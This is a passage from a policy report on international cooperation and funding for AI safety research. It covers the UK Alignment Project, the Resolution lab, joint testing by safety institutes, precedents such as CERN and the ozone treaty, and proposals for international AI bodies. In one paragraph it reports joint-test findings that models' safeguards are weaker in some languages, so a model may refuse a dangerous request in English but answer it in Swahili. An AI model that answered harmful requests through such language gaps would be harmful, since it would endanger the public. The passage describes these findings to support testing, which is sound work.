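The website gives no reason. The most likely one is that the people who ran the fund left. In June Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and members of its alignment team founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group. Irving had said at the fund's launch that international coordination was necessary. The departures may not be the only reason, but an institute-wide shortage of money looks less likely, given the £120 million the institute received in October.

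The founders' plans for Resolution also show the limits of a fund that gives many small grants. They argue that researchers working on different parts of alignment need to talk constantly, and that separate organisations sharing ideas every six months could do so only a few times if superintelligence arrives within a few years. They also expect AI companies to withhold their best models from outside groups without strong security, which a large organisation can more easily afford. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

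A single large team has drawbacks too. Its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce, that the team may recruit people other groups need, and that it does not plan to train early-career researchers. If experienced people are scarcer than money, doubling a safety budget will produce less than twice as much research. Academic grants for newcomers would ease that shortage, but only after several years.

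Resolution received its grant six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to its first awards, though it had to compare hundreds of proposals and answer to several backers. Governments that want to share costs will struggle to match a single donor's speed. They can offer more stable funding, but only if the programme can survive the departure of a few key people. The Alignment Project's first planned renewal apparently did not survive such departures.

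It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its research. The first grants date from February 2026, and the institute's accounts of them describe plans rather than findings. Even good results would not show whether the researchers would have done the same work with other money. The institute asks applicants to its Challenge Fund to propose research that would not otherwise happen, and an evaluation of the Alignment Project should ask both successful and rejected applicants whether their work would have happened without its funding.

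### Shared tests and shared reports

Governments have cooperated more widely where they did not have to share a budget. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done for their own institutes. The new name fits the members' joint work, which has mostly been comparing ways of testing models.

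They carried out three joint exercises before the change of name:

| Date | What the institutes tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One of Meta's Llama models, on general knowledge, several languages and made-up facts | Small differences in method can change a model's results |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts about five kinds of harm | Safeguards are stronger in some languages than others, and so is the reliability of the graders |
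| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Mostly lessons about how to test agents, which was the purpose of the exercise |

These findings are modest, but they matter for any joint programme. If two institutes get different results because they set up a test differently, the same model could pass in one country and fail in another. Neither government could then safely rely on the other's tests, and both would have to pay for their own. The language exercise also shows the value of having many contributors, since Kenya can find Swahili speakers to check translations more easily than Britain can. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili also endangers English speakers.

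The exercises improved testing methods, which does not in itself make a model safer. The network has also lost some influence. The United States took part in the first exercise but not the one on agents, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that the American withdrawal from joint testing has left the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". The other members can still develop methods without the American government, but they have less influence over the American companies that make most of the leading closed models.

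In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership they had begun in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to work on compatible security standards, exchange information about frontier models and regularly discuss testing methods. They will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The announcement includes no budget, so it is better evidence that the two governments want to cooperate than that they will pay to do so.

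Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, and Bengio chairs it. A large group of experts reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the available safeguards work. They do not recommend particular policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily use the same document. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026. A shared review costs little and spares each government from commissioning its own, but it can only summarise research that others have funded.

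The Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for AI safety research. Its first edition came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, with participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. It divides the research into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Their agreement on priorities suggests that American and Chinese scientists could agree on what a joint fund should pay for. But they attended as experts and could not commit their governments, and neither this edition nor the 2026 one comes with a budget.

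### Whether shared research would help a rival

The national security objection to joint research is that safety work can reveal how to build more capable models. One of the Alignment Project's grants shows why this worry is reasonable. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are developing an AI training method with more predictable outcomes, which could help developers steer a model away from unsafe behaviour. They will also test whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, published results would help all developers, including those in rival countries, build better models.

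*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for safer subjects for joint projects. It considers how such a project might backfire by advancing dangerous abilities everywhere, helping a rival more than one's own side, exposing sensitive information, or giving a rival an opportunity for sabotage. It concludes that the danger depends heavily on the subject, and that two kinds of work may be suitable even for countries as mistrustful as the United States and China.

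One is research on verification, or ways to check that another country is keeping an agreement. Examples include methods for confirming what a data centre's chips have been doing without seeing the models on them. Such research does little to help anyone make a model more capable. It is also better done jointly, because neither side would trust a device the other had designed alone. The other is work on shared protocols, such as common procedures for testing a model or responding to an accident. A country loses little when a rival adopts a better emergency procedure, and it may gain if the rival's next accident does less damage.

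Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may contain useful information about making one, and a rival can learn from the results which of a country's models are most capable. Institutes can publish the general method and keep the questions secret, or share the details only with close allies, as Britain and Canada plan to do. Countries outside the alliance then remain less able to test their own models.

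The objection is therefore sound for only some research. It is a good reason to review results before publishing them, as Resolution intends to do for work that could be misused. It does not count against a fund that begins with verification and protocols, though such a fund would leave out much of the research that the Alignment Project supports.

### Whether companies' money buys influence

A company that pays for safety research might steer it towards convenient problems or away from findings that would embarrass the company. This conflict of interest is greater in Britain because the AI Security Institute both tests OpenAI's models and runs a fund that takes OpenAI's money. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) described the company contributions as coming "amid questions over digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the technology it depends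 on.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that its grant does not influence which projects are selected and only increases the number that the fund can support. This is believable for the first round, since OpenAI describes the additional projects as already vetted. It would be less reassuring in later rounds, when a fund that relied on OpenAI for a fifth of its money might hesitate to support a project the company disliked.

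Personal connections are a smaller concern. The fund's advisers include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and a researcher at Google DeepMind. Bengio is another adviser, and LawZero is among the recipients. The institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, and that the advisers guide the fund's direction. Qualified advisers with no connections to applicants or developers would be hard to find in a field this small. Publishing how the fund handles such conflicts would take little effort.

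Companies have promised much more to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI is to give £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). At face value, this is up to twice what the government is paying. But a company sets the price of its own credits and may spend much less than their face value to provide them, and the laboratory can use them only for that company's services. The arrangement may leave the laboratory dependent on its donors' technology. The conflict of interest is milder than at the AI Security Institute, though, because the laboratory's initial work is to detect diseases and develop treatments, not to judge the companies' models.

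Turning down company money would not remove the problem entirely. Resolution decided against joining an AI company partly so that it could speak out if it finds that alignment is too difficult. It takes its money from a charity instead, which for now makes it dependent on a single donor. It also expects more money for the field from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Taxes are the most independent source of funds, and a government could raise them through a compulsory levy on AI companies, which could not withdraw the money after an unwelcome finding.

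### Institutes without legal powers

Most AI safety institutes can test a model only if its developer agrees. British ministers set up the AI Security Institute without legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that when a company refuses to provide a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The institute's remit changed twice in 15 months, narrowing from broad AI safety to national security. Ministers can redirect it so easily that it is an unreliable basis for a long international programme.

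The voluntary system has produced some results. In a written answer in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government said that the institute's tests had found many weaknesses in AI models, and that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with them before release. Developers have good reason to cooperate on such problems, because the tests require little of them and a weakness does less damage if the institute finds it privately than if criminals find it after release. The government did not say how serious the weaknesses were or how many the companies left unaddressed.

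Cooperation is less dependable where fixing a problem would delay a product or make it less popular. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an exchange in the House of Commons in May, in which a minister listed the protections that have legal force, including rules on how people use AI and new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and described other requirements as voluntary. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds then said that the institute's work had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The case suggests that the British system had no effective way to stop a release on safety grounds. It is a poor test of the institute's technical skill, since sexualised images are not the institute's main concern.

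Legal powers would not be enough either. In November 2026 the institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even if a regulator could block models that fail a test, it could not conclude that those that pass are safe. Research has to produce better tests and alignment methods.

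A joint fund can supply money but not legal power, so it could pay for excellent tests and still have no frontier model to run them on. The least demanding remedy would be a law requiring developers to disclose when they refuse an institute access, which would at least make refusal embarrassing. A stronger law would make testing a condition of sale. Countries that already shared methods and accepted one another's results could let companies sell in all of them after a single test.

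## Lessons from CERN, the ozone treaty and other joint programmes

Governments considering a joint AI safety fund can learn from five older programmes. Since the 1950s, governments have shared the cost of particle physics, climate assessments, protection of the ozone layer and fusion research, and the United States has paid to secure weapons in the former Soviet Union. These cases show how particular ways of dividing the money and the work have turned out, but five are too few to prove why some cooperation succeeds.

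| Programme | Who paid, and how they set the shares | Cost | What it delivered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, since 1954 | 25 member states, according to national income | CHF 1.23 billion (about $1.5 billion) in 2026 | Major discoveries, including the Higgs boson | The next collider does not yet have secure funding |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), since 1988 | About 25 governments, voluntarily | Roughly $4 million a year in 2017 | Reports that governments accept as a basis for climate talks | One donor's withdrawal removed nearly half the budget |
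| The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, since 1991 | Richer countries, on an agreed scale | $6.2 billion in budgets up to 2026 | Help for developing countries to give up harmful chemicals | Some illegal production, and budgets below the estimated need |
| Nunn-Lugar, from 1991 | Mainly the United States | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | More than 7,600 nuclear warheads taken out of service | Russia ended most of the cooperation by 2015 |
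| ITER, since 2006 | The EU about 45%, and six other members about 9% each, mostly in parts | More than €20 billion | A partly built fusion reactor | The planned start has moved from 2016 to 2034 |

The ozone total adds up the budgets that the Multilateral Fund lists for each three-year period. It counts some money twice, because unspent money reappears in later budgets.

### Why some programmes worked better than others

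CERN's members wanted particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. According to CERN's list of contributions for 2026, Germany pays 20.4%, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.2%. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, explains that the shares depend on average national income over three years, but every member has one vote. CERN's founding convention rules out military work. Several members closed their own physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN, which made it hard for them to leave.

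Frazier also says that members contribute without any guarantee of getting their money back in contracts. However, CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* tracks these returns by dividing each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget, and calls a country "poorly balanced" if the result is below 1. Germany pays about 20% of the budget, so it would score about 0.5 if its companies won 10% of the contracts. A joint AI fund would probably face more complaints about unequal returns, because much of its money would go to the few companies that sell advanced chips and cloud computing.

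CERN is a better precedent for an alliance of medium-sized countries than for a partnership between the United States and China, though people often cite it as proof that rivals can cooperate. It began as 12 European countries pooling their money, partly to catch up with the United States. In one brochure, CERN lists European leadership in particle physics among its achievements. In another, on a proposed collider costing about CHF 15 billion, it warns that China may build a similar machine first.

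The United States tried to build a giant collider largely by itself, and Congress cancelled it in 1993. Frazier notes that CERN was working on a similar machine for nearly one-eighth of the cost. This comparison overstates CERN's advantage, because CERN already had a tunnel and planned a less powerful collider. But the cancellation shows that a large economy does not guarantee steady funding.

The IPCC uses volunteer experts to review published research and does none of its own. Its 195 member governments take part in the process. According to Frazier, the panel's fifth assessment attracted more than 142,000 comments. Governments find it hard to disown a report they have helped to check, and the first report, published in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention. But each assessment takes six or seven years, and some authors have described the work as unsustainable. When the Trump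 administration withdrew about $2 million in 2017, other countries and the panel's reserves could cover the loss, but they could not so easily rescue a laboratory with a large computing bill.

The strongest precedent for paying together to prevent a shared danger is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an environmental advocacy group, gives much of the credit to the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply. The treaty's ban on trading the controlled chemicals with non-members also helped a lot, because countries that refused to join lost suppliers and customers. Chemical companies also developed affordable substitutes. Progress is slower where good substitutes are missing. For example, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that aircraft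 still carry halon 1301 to put out fires.

The United States had reason to protect the ozone layer whatever other countries did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol's limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion, or roughly $65 for every dollar spent, even if no other country adopted them. Jones's estimate for AI safety, which is much less certain, is a benefit of about $3 for the first dollar spent. A large country therefore had a much clearer reason to pay for ozone protection than it has to pay for AI safety.

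Even this treaty has trouble raising money. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* gave the fund $965 million for 2024 to 2026, but only $525.6 million was to come from new contributions. In November 2026 the members approved $695 million for the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's experts had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. If the $695 million is the whole budget, it covers 41% to 57% of the estimated need.

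The treaty is still producing results. In 2016 its members extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of these gases peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all members have met their first targets.

The United States paid for most of the Nunn-Lugar programme to remove a threat to itself. In 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. Russia accepted the help because it was short of money. The programme also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory.

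Some of the money was wasted. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel for space launches. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work soon afterwards, as it grew richer and relations worsened. A programme that relies on one partner needing money may end when that partner grows richer.

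ITER, in southern France, has suffered from divided control. Its members contribute mostly finished parts instead of cash, because each wants its own companies to learn how to make them. South Korea and Europe built different sections of the same reactor vessel. In 2022 engineers reported faults where the sections were supposed to join, as well as cracks in cooling pipes, and repairs lengthened an already long delay. A manager with a cash budget could have bought each component from a single supplier, though some members might then have refused to pay. ITER has at least proved durable, and the United States, China and Russia have all remained members throughout the war in Ukraine.

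### Designs for new AI bodies

Besides the AI Safety Project, Ho and colleagues proposed three other kinds of international AI institution in 2023. Their Commission on Frontier AI would resemble the IPCC. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for airlines. A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced AI to poorer countries, much as the international partnership Gavi brings them vaccines.

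Frazier proposes an international body to research AI's risks. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) draws mainly on nuclear energy and weapons programmes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a coalition that would build artificial general intelligence. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue against a single central body in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025).

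| Proposal | What it would fund | Who would pay | Who would control the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | Expert reports on risks and opportunities | Not settled, but probably governments | Scientists, with some protection from political pressure |
| Risk-research body (Frazier) | Regular reports on AI's dangers, and possibly new research | Governments, private institutions and others | Experts, who would publish their methods and findings |
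| Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) or International AI Agency (Belfield) | Standards, help in applying them, and inspections | Not settled | The organisation and its member states |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Access to advanced AI for countries that lack it | Member states, development programmes and companies | The collaborative, which would restrict dangerous systems |
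| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Large-scale safety research | Probably governments, AI companies and civil society | Everyone for safety findings, and members for some commercial inventions |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Training frontier models | The United States, its allies and companies | Mainly the US government |
| Coalition project (Forethought) | Building artificial general intelligence | Members and private investors, who would buy shares | The project, with 52% of votes held by the United States |
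| Distributed networks (Kerry and colleagues) | Work by many standards bodies, safety institutes and forums | Each body's own backers | Each body separately |

Frazier thinks an IPCC for AI is more realistic than a CERN for AI, because it needs less money and governments would not have to hand over computing power or specialists. He thinks that, unlike the IPCC, the body would have to pay its experts, who have well-paid alternatives, and report much more often than every six or seven years. He also wants research to come before regulation. That order makes sense for reviewing published work, but it is a weakness if the researchers need models that companies won't show them, because a law may be needed to get access.

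Belfield's other two institutions would mainly restrict companies and countries rather than provide funding. National regulators would require risk assessments before very large training runs, and a Secure Chips Agreement would allow the most advanced chips to go only to countries whose rules the international agency had certified. This would give the agency a trade penalty like the ozone treaty's. Belfield thinks the agreement could work because many of the steps in making AI chips can each be performed by only one to three companies, while the internationally controlled items used in nuclear programmes each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

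A country denied chips may build its own chip industry. Frazier suspects that American export controls have already increased Chinese investment in chipmaking. Countries outside the ozone treaty had less reason to build their own industries, because they could join and buy the substitutes. A chip agreement would similarly discourage China from building its own industry only if China could join on terms it found acceptable.

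Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better comparison for the allied partnership than CERN. The United States led the programme, and allies received work and early access according to what they paid. He acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending. He also ranks an allied AI project as less feasible than a private or purely national one, although he expects it to be safer and more legitimate.

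Dividing the computers among members, as ITER divided its components, would satisfy more governments but slow the work. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. He would put the main cluster in the United States.

Forethought models its proposed AI project on Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964 under American leadership. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI and ban very large training runs elsewhere unless the project approved them. Half of the computers would be in the United States, and every founding government would have access to switches that could shut them down.

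With 52% of the votes, the United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the shares between them. If every share carried a vote, all nine founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed, so a single ally could block a major decision unless later members voted for it. The United States could also veto any major decision, including one to delay a model it favoured. The proposal's author has since become less sure that such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might lead companies to solve alignment.

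Kerry and colleagues argue that many overlapping organisations can adapt faster than one central body, and that if one fails, others can continue. They point to the internet, which has no central government, and to principles that the OECD adopted in 2019 and the G20 countries then took up. A British database lists 254 AI standards, some still in preparation, which shows a lot of activity and probably some duplication. Networks are good at spreading common tests and standards but worse at funding expensive research, because no member is responsible for filling the gaps. Kerry and colleagues concede that engineers had to add security to the internet after building it.

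### Whether the comparisons hold for AI

#### Commercial and military value

CERN's members lose little by publishing what they learn about subatomic particles, but a discovery about frontier AI may be worth billions of dollars to a company and may also improve a weapon. For this reason, Frazier doubts that governments would pool their best AI resources. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project to build frontier AI neither feasible nor desirable.

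The Nunn-Lugar programme got American contractors and officials into some of Russia's most sensitive military sites, which shows that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology when the task is narrow and both gain from it. However, the two countries were destroying surplus weapons, and neither had to reveal how to build better ones. The closest equivalents for AI are the shared emergency procedures and the methods of checking that agreements are kept, both discussed in the previous section.

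Nunn-Lugar's approach of paying other countries to secure their weapons applies less well to AI. Leading AI companies do not need foreign aid to protect their models, and China is not as short of money as Russia was in the 1990s. Such payments make more sense for governments that cannot afford protection themselves.

#### An unknown danger threshold

In the laboratory games, groups that did not know how much they had to contribute nearly always failed. The ozone negotiators faced similar uncertainty in 1987, when scientists could not say exactly how much of each chemical the atmosphere could tolerate. Governments agreed on a definite target anyway, a 50% cut in the main chemicals by 1999. In 1990, after the evidence had strengthened, they tightened the target to a complete phase-out.

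An AI agreement could do the same by setting a fixed budget, or a list of tests that every frontier model must pass, and revising it regularly. But AI leaves less room for late correction. Ozone damage builds up over decades, so governments had time to tighten the rules, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model after its release.

Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They later attributed much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace. Belfield describes one possible substitute for this evidence, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. This doesn't reveal the work itself to the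 auditor, but it only covers chips the auditor knows about.

#### Companies with far larger budgets

The four companies plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, nearly 500 times CERN's budget. At that rate, they would spend as much in about three days as the Multilateral Fund's combined budgets since 1991. A public project with CERN's budget could not keep up with them in building frontier models.

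Belfield expected governments to gain a role in frontier AI because the largest computing clusters might eventually become too expensive for companies. So far, companies have been able to pay for them. Allied governments have more to offer through their control over chip-making equipment, electricity and access to customers than through their money.

Safety testing is different, because a tester does not have to build what it tests. Frazier gives the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation backed by insurers, who expect safer cars to mean fewer claims. Fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run its tests on new vehicles, and their results have influenced car makers and regulators.

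Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop many AI tests through the same online access that customers buy. Studying a model's inner workings requires its trained parameters, but an older, less sensitive model may be good enough. Such limited access is more useful for testing than for alignment research, some of which needs the newest models and large amounts of computing power.

If CERN's members set up a testing fund of $300 million a year and divided the cost as they do for CERN, Germany would pay about $61 million, Britain $45 million, France $39 million and Estonia half a million. Britain's share would be about half of what it spent on its own AI Security Institute in 2025, and the whole fund would be more than three times that spending. Money is therefore not the main obstacle to joint testing, though CERN's scale of contributions leaves out the United States and China,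 where the leading developers are.

Access to AI models is harder to arrange. A crash-test laboratory can buy any car from a dealer, but nobody can buy a model that its developer has not yet released.

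## What governments have argued and agreed

Between September and November 2026, governments took part in at least five new agreements or joint statements on AI. In two of them, national leaders called for independent testing of the most capable models. None of the five is known to create a joint fund for safety research.

A government's refusal to sign texts like these is better evidence of its views than its signature. Signing commits it to little when there is no budget, deadline or penalty, so a refusal suggests that it objects even to the words.

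### From Bletchley to competitiveness

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at Sunak's summit. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep meeting and to support research, but accepted no binding duties and set aside no money.

The G7 group of rich democracies was also cautious that year. In a voluntary code, it asked developers to test for biological threats, invest in cybersecurity and check whether models could copy themselves (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). But at the G7's June 2025 summit in Canada, its leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that never uses the word "safety". It covers the strain on power grids and the danger of being left out of the AI boom, but not biological threats or fraud.

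The change was already visible at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where the main news was more than €100 billion of investment. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, which China signed. Britain objected that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had stopped caring about safety.

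Counting words is also a crude way to judge policy. Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025, but Kraus notes that several institutes continued to test models together. The change in language matters more where governments also dropped plans for laws. In the first half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability law, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act.

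Kraus attributes much of the shift to Donald Trump's return to office, but France had changed its position earlier. In 2022 it proposed that the AI Act should cover general-purpose models. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". In the meantime a French start-up, Mistral, had raised €105 million. One of its founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the cost of complying could kill the company.

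The timing does not prove that Mistral changed French policy, but the government itself cited competition with foreign companies. France is therefore a clear example of how the hope of hosting AI companies can weaken a government's support for regulation. But the effect was not permanent. In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron led a new declaration on AI safety, which Mistral signed.

### The American case for competitiveness

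The Trump administration has made the fullest official case for putting the country's lead in AI first. It argues that AI will make the leading country richer and more powerful, that rules slow developers down, and that China would take advantage of any delay. In Paris, Vance said that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told officials to review past decisions by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, and to seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Kraus, the plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

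In its plan, the administration also recommended research on how to understand and control models, and it did not deny that they could be dangerous. It objected mainly to other countries having a say. It complained in the plan that "too many" international efforts had promoted burdensome rules, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

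Commercial interests are part of this objection. Vance criticised the EU's privacy law, under which regulators have imposed penalties of up to $1.3 billion. Trump threatened tariffs against digital taxes and other foreign measures that he considered unfair to American companies. One task of the renamed American institute is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The United States could hold this position even if it were not racing China, so better relations with China would not necessarily make it accept foreign rules.

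In 2026 the administration became more willing to intervene. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, reported that Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight in May because of concerns about the policy, then signed another less than two weeks later. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, had just called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

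The order Trump signed on 2 June is mostly about cyber defence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting military and civilian government systems among the order's priorities. CGTN reports that the order also sets up a clearing house where agencies and companies can voluntarily work together to find and fix software weaknesses. A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two documents as a turn away from giving companies a relatively free hand.

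The administration went much further with Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department made the company cut off all foreigners, including those living in the United States, from its two newest models, according to The National (2026). Few safety rules would interfere with a business so abruptly. American policy has therefore been more consistent about keeping AI under American control than about regulating lightly.

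Sebastian Mallaby argues in *The AI Trilemma* that a government cannot maximise national security, economic security and the security of its society all at once. The order to Anthropic fits his argument, since it kept powerful models away from possible enemies at the cost of foreign sales. Selling the same models everywhere would earn more but make misuse easier. Testing them for longer might protect the public but would reduce the lead over China.

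The trilemma shows that governments have to give something up, but not how much. A three-month test of one new model and a permanent ban on all new models both trade growth for safety, but the ban gives up far more growth. Safety research can make the trade-off less severe. If a better test takes a week instead of three months, a government gets the same protection with less delay.

### What China says it wants

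China's public position is almost the opposite of America's. At a G20 meeting in September 2026, its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, called for a fair global system of AI governance with broad support, and for the UN to be the main channel for setting standards. He also defended open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, according to the Chinese financial news service Yicai (*二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行*, 2026). He cited President Xi Jinping's call that year for countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards.

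China would give up little under these proposals. The UN usually works by consensus, so China could block a standard it disliked. Widely used open-source models also help Chinese companies win customers and influence abroad. It is less clear whether China would let outsiders check what its developers do. Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model parameters and training methods.

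Chatham House also argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. That is true of American companies, but no American law can make a Chinese developer test a model before publishing it. If Washington came to see Chinese models as a serious danger to Americans, it would have a selfish reason to negotiate.

Both governments currently refuse to give foreigners authority over their AI companies. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty with inspections, but a smaller one to a narrow agreement. Under President Joe Biden, the two countries agreed to limit the role of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons without either having to open a laboratory to the other.

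The politics have since become harder. While announcing an agreement with American AI companies in the autumn of 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

### Does deregulation keep a country ahead?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the competitiveness argument. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to lead in AI. He argues that giving up the rules will not bring the promised lasting lead, faster innovation or stronger national security. If every country removes its safeguards to get ahead, none gains a lasting advantage and all face more danger. This is the same reasoning as in the race models, but Abiri tries to support it with evidence.

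On whether a lead can last, he points to the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That fits with how open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, although test scores tend to bunch together once most models do well.

A short lead can still be valuable. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks that models can complete grows two- to fourfold in four to seven months. In Gan's 18-month takeoff scenario, a lead of that length would cover between a fifth and two-fifths of the period. Abiri is probably right that deregulation cannot produce a permanent lead, but someone who expects the decisive period to be very short can still want to be ahead when it comes.

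His claim about innovation is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. But those standards gave companies a reason to develop cleaner cars, which changed the direction of innovation and not necessarily the total amount. The losses that economists measured under privacy and labour laws also suggest that removing a badly designed rule can speed up innovation. However, those losses do not refute the narrower claim that exempting a few very rich developers from safety tests would add little innovation.

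Abiri warns that weaker rules give hostile states better tools for propaganda, make biological weapons easier to build and eventually guarantee that someone will deploy an AI nobody can control. "Guarantee" is too strong, since no evidence could establish it. But the victims of American models in the break-ins of 2026 included an American company, Hugging Face, which supports his more modest point that the systems a country's own companies build can harm it, as can a rival's.

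### Preparing society instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

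Their priorities are to reform institutions and to make society more resilient. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. It means being able to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, for example by repairing vulnerable software or detecting a new disease early. Resilience is much easier politically than a treaty because a country can start without anyone else's consent. Even governments that dislike regulation will pay for it, as with the American clearing house for software weaknesses.

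One difficulty with this approach is that if organisations are slow to adopt AI, they are likely to be slow to build defences against it too. This may be why Kapoor and colleagues pair institutional reform with resilience. Better defences also offer little protection if an AI system escapes human control altogether, a danger that people who expect superintelligence take much more seriously.

The conflict between resilience and safety research is therefore more about money than principle. Britain's security spending in October 2026 paid for both, but most of the money went to biological and cyber defence.

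### The agreements of autumn 2026

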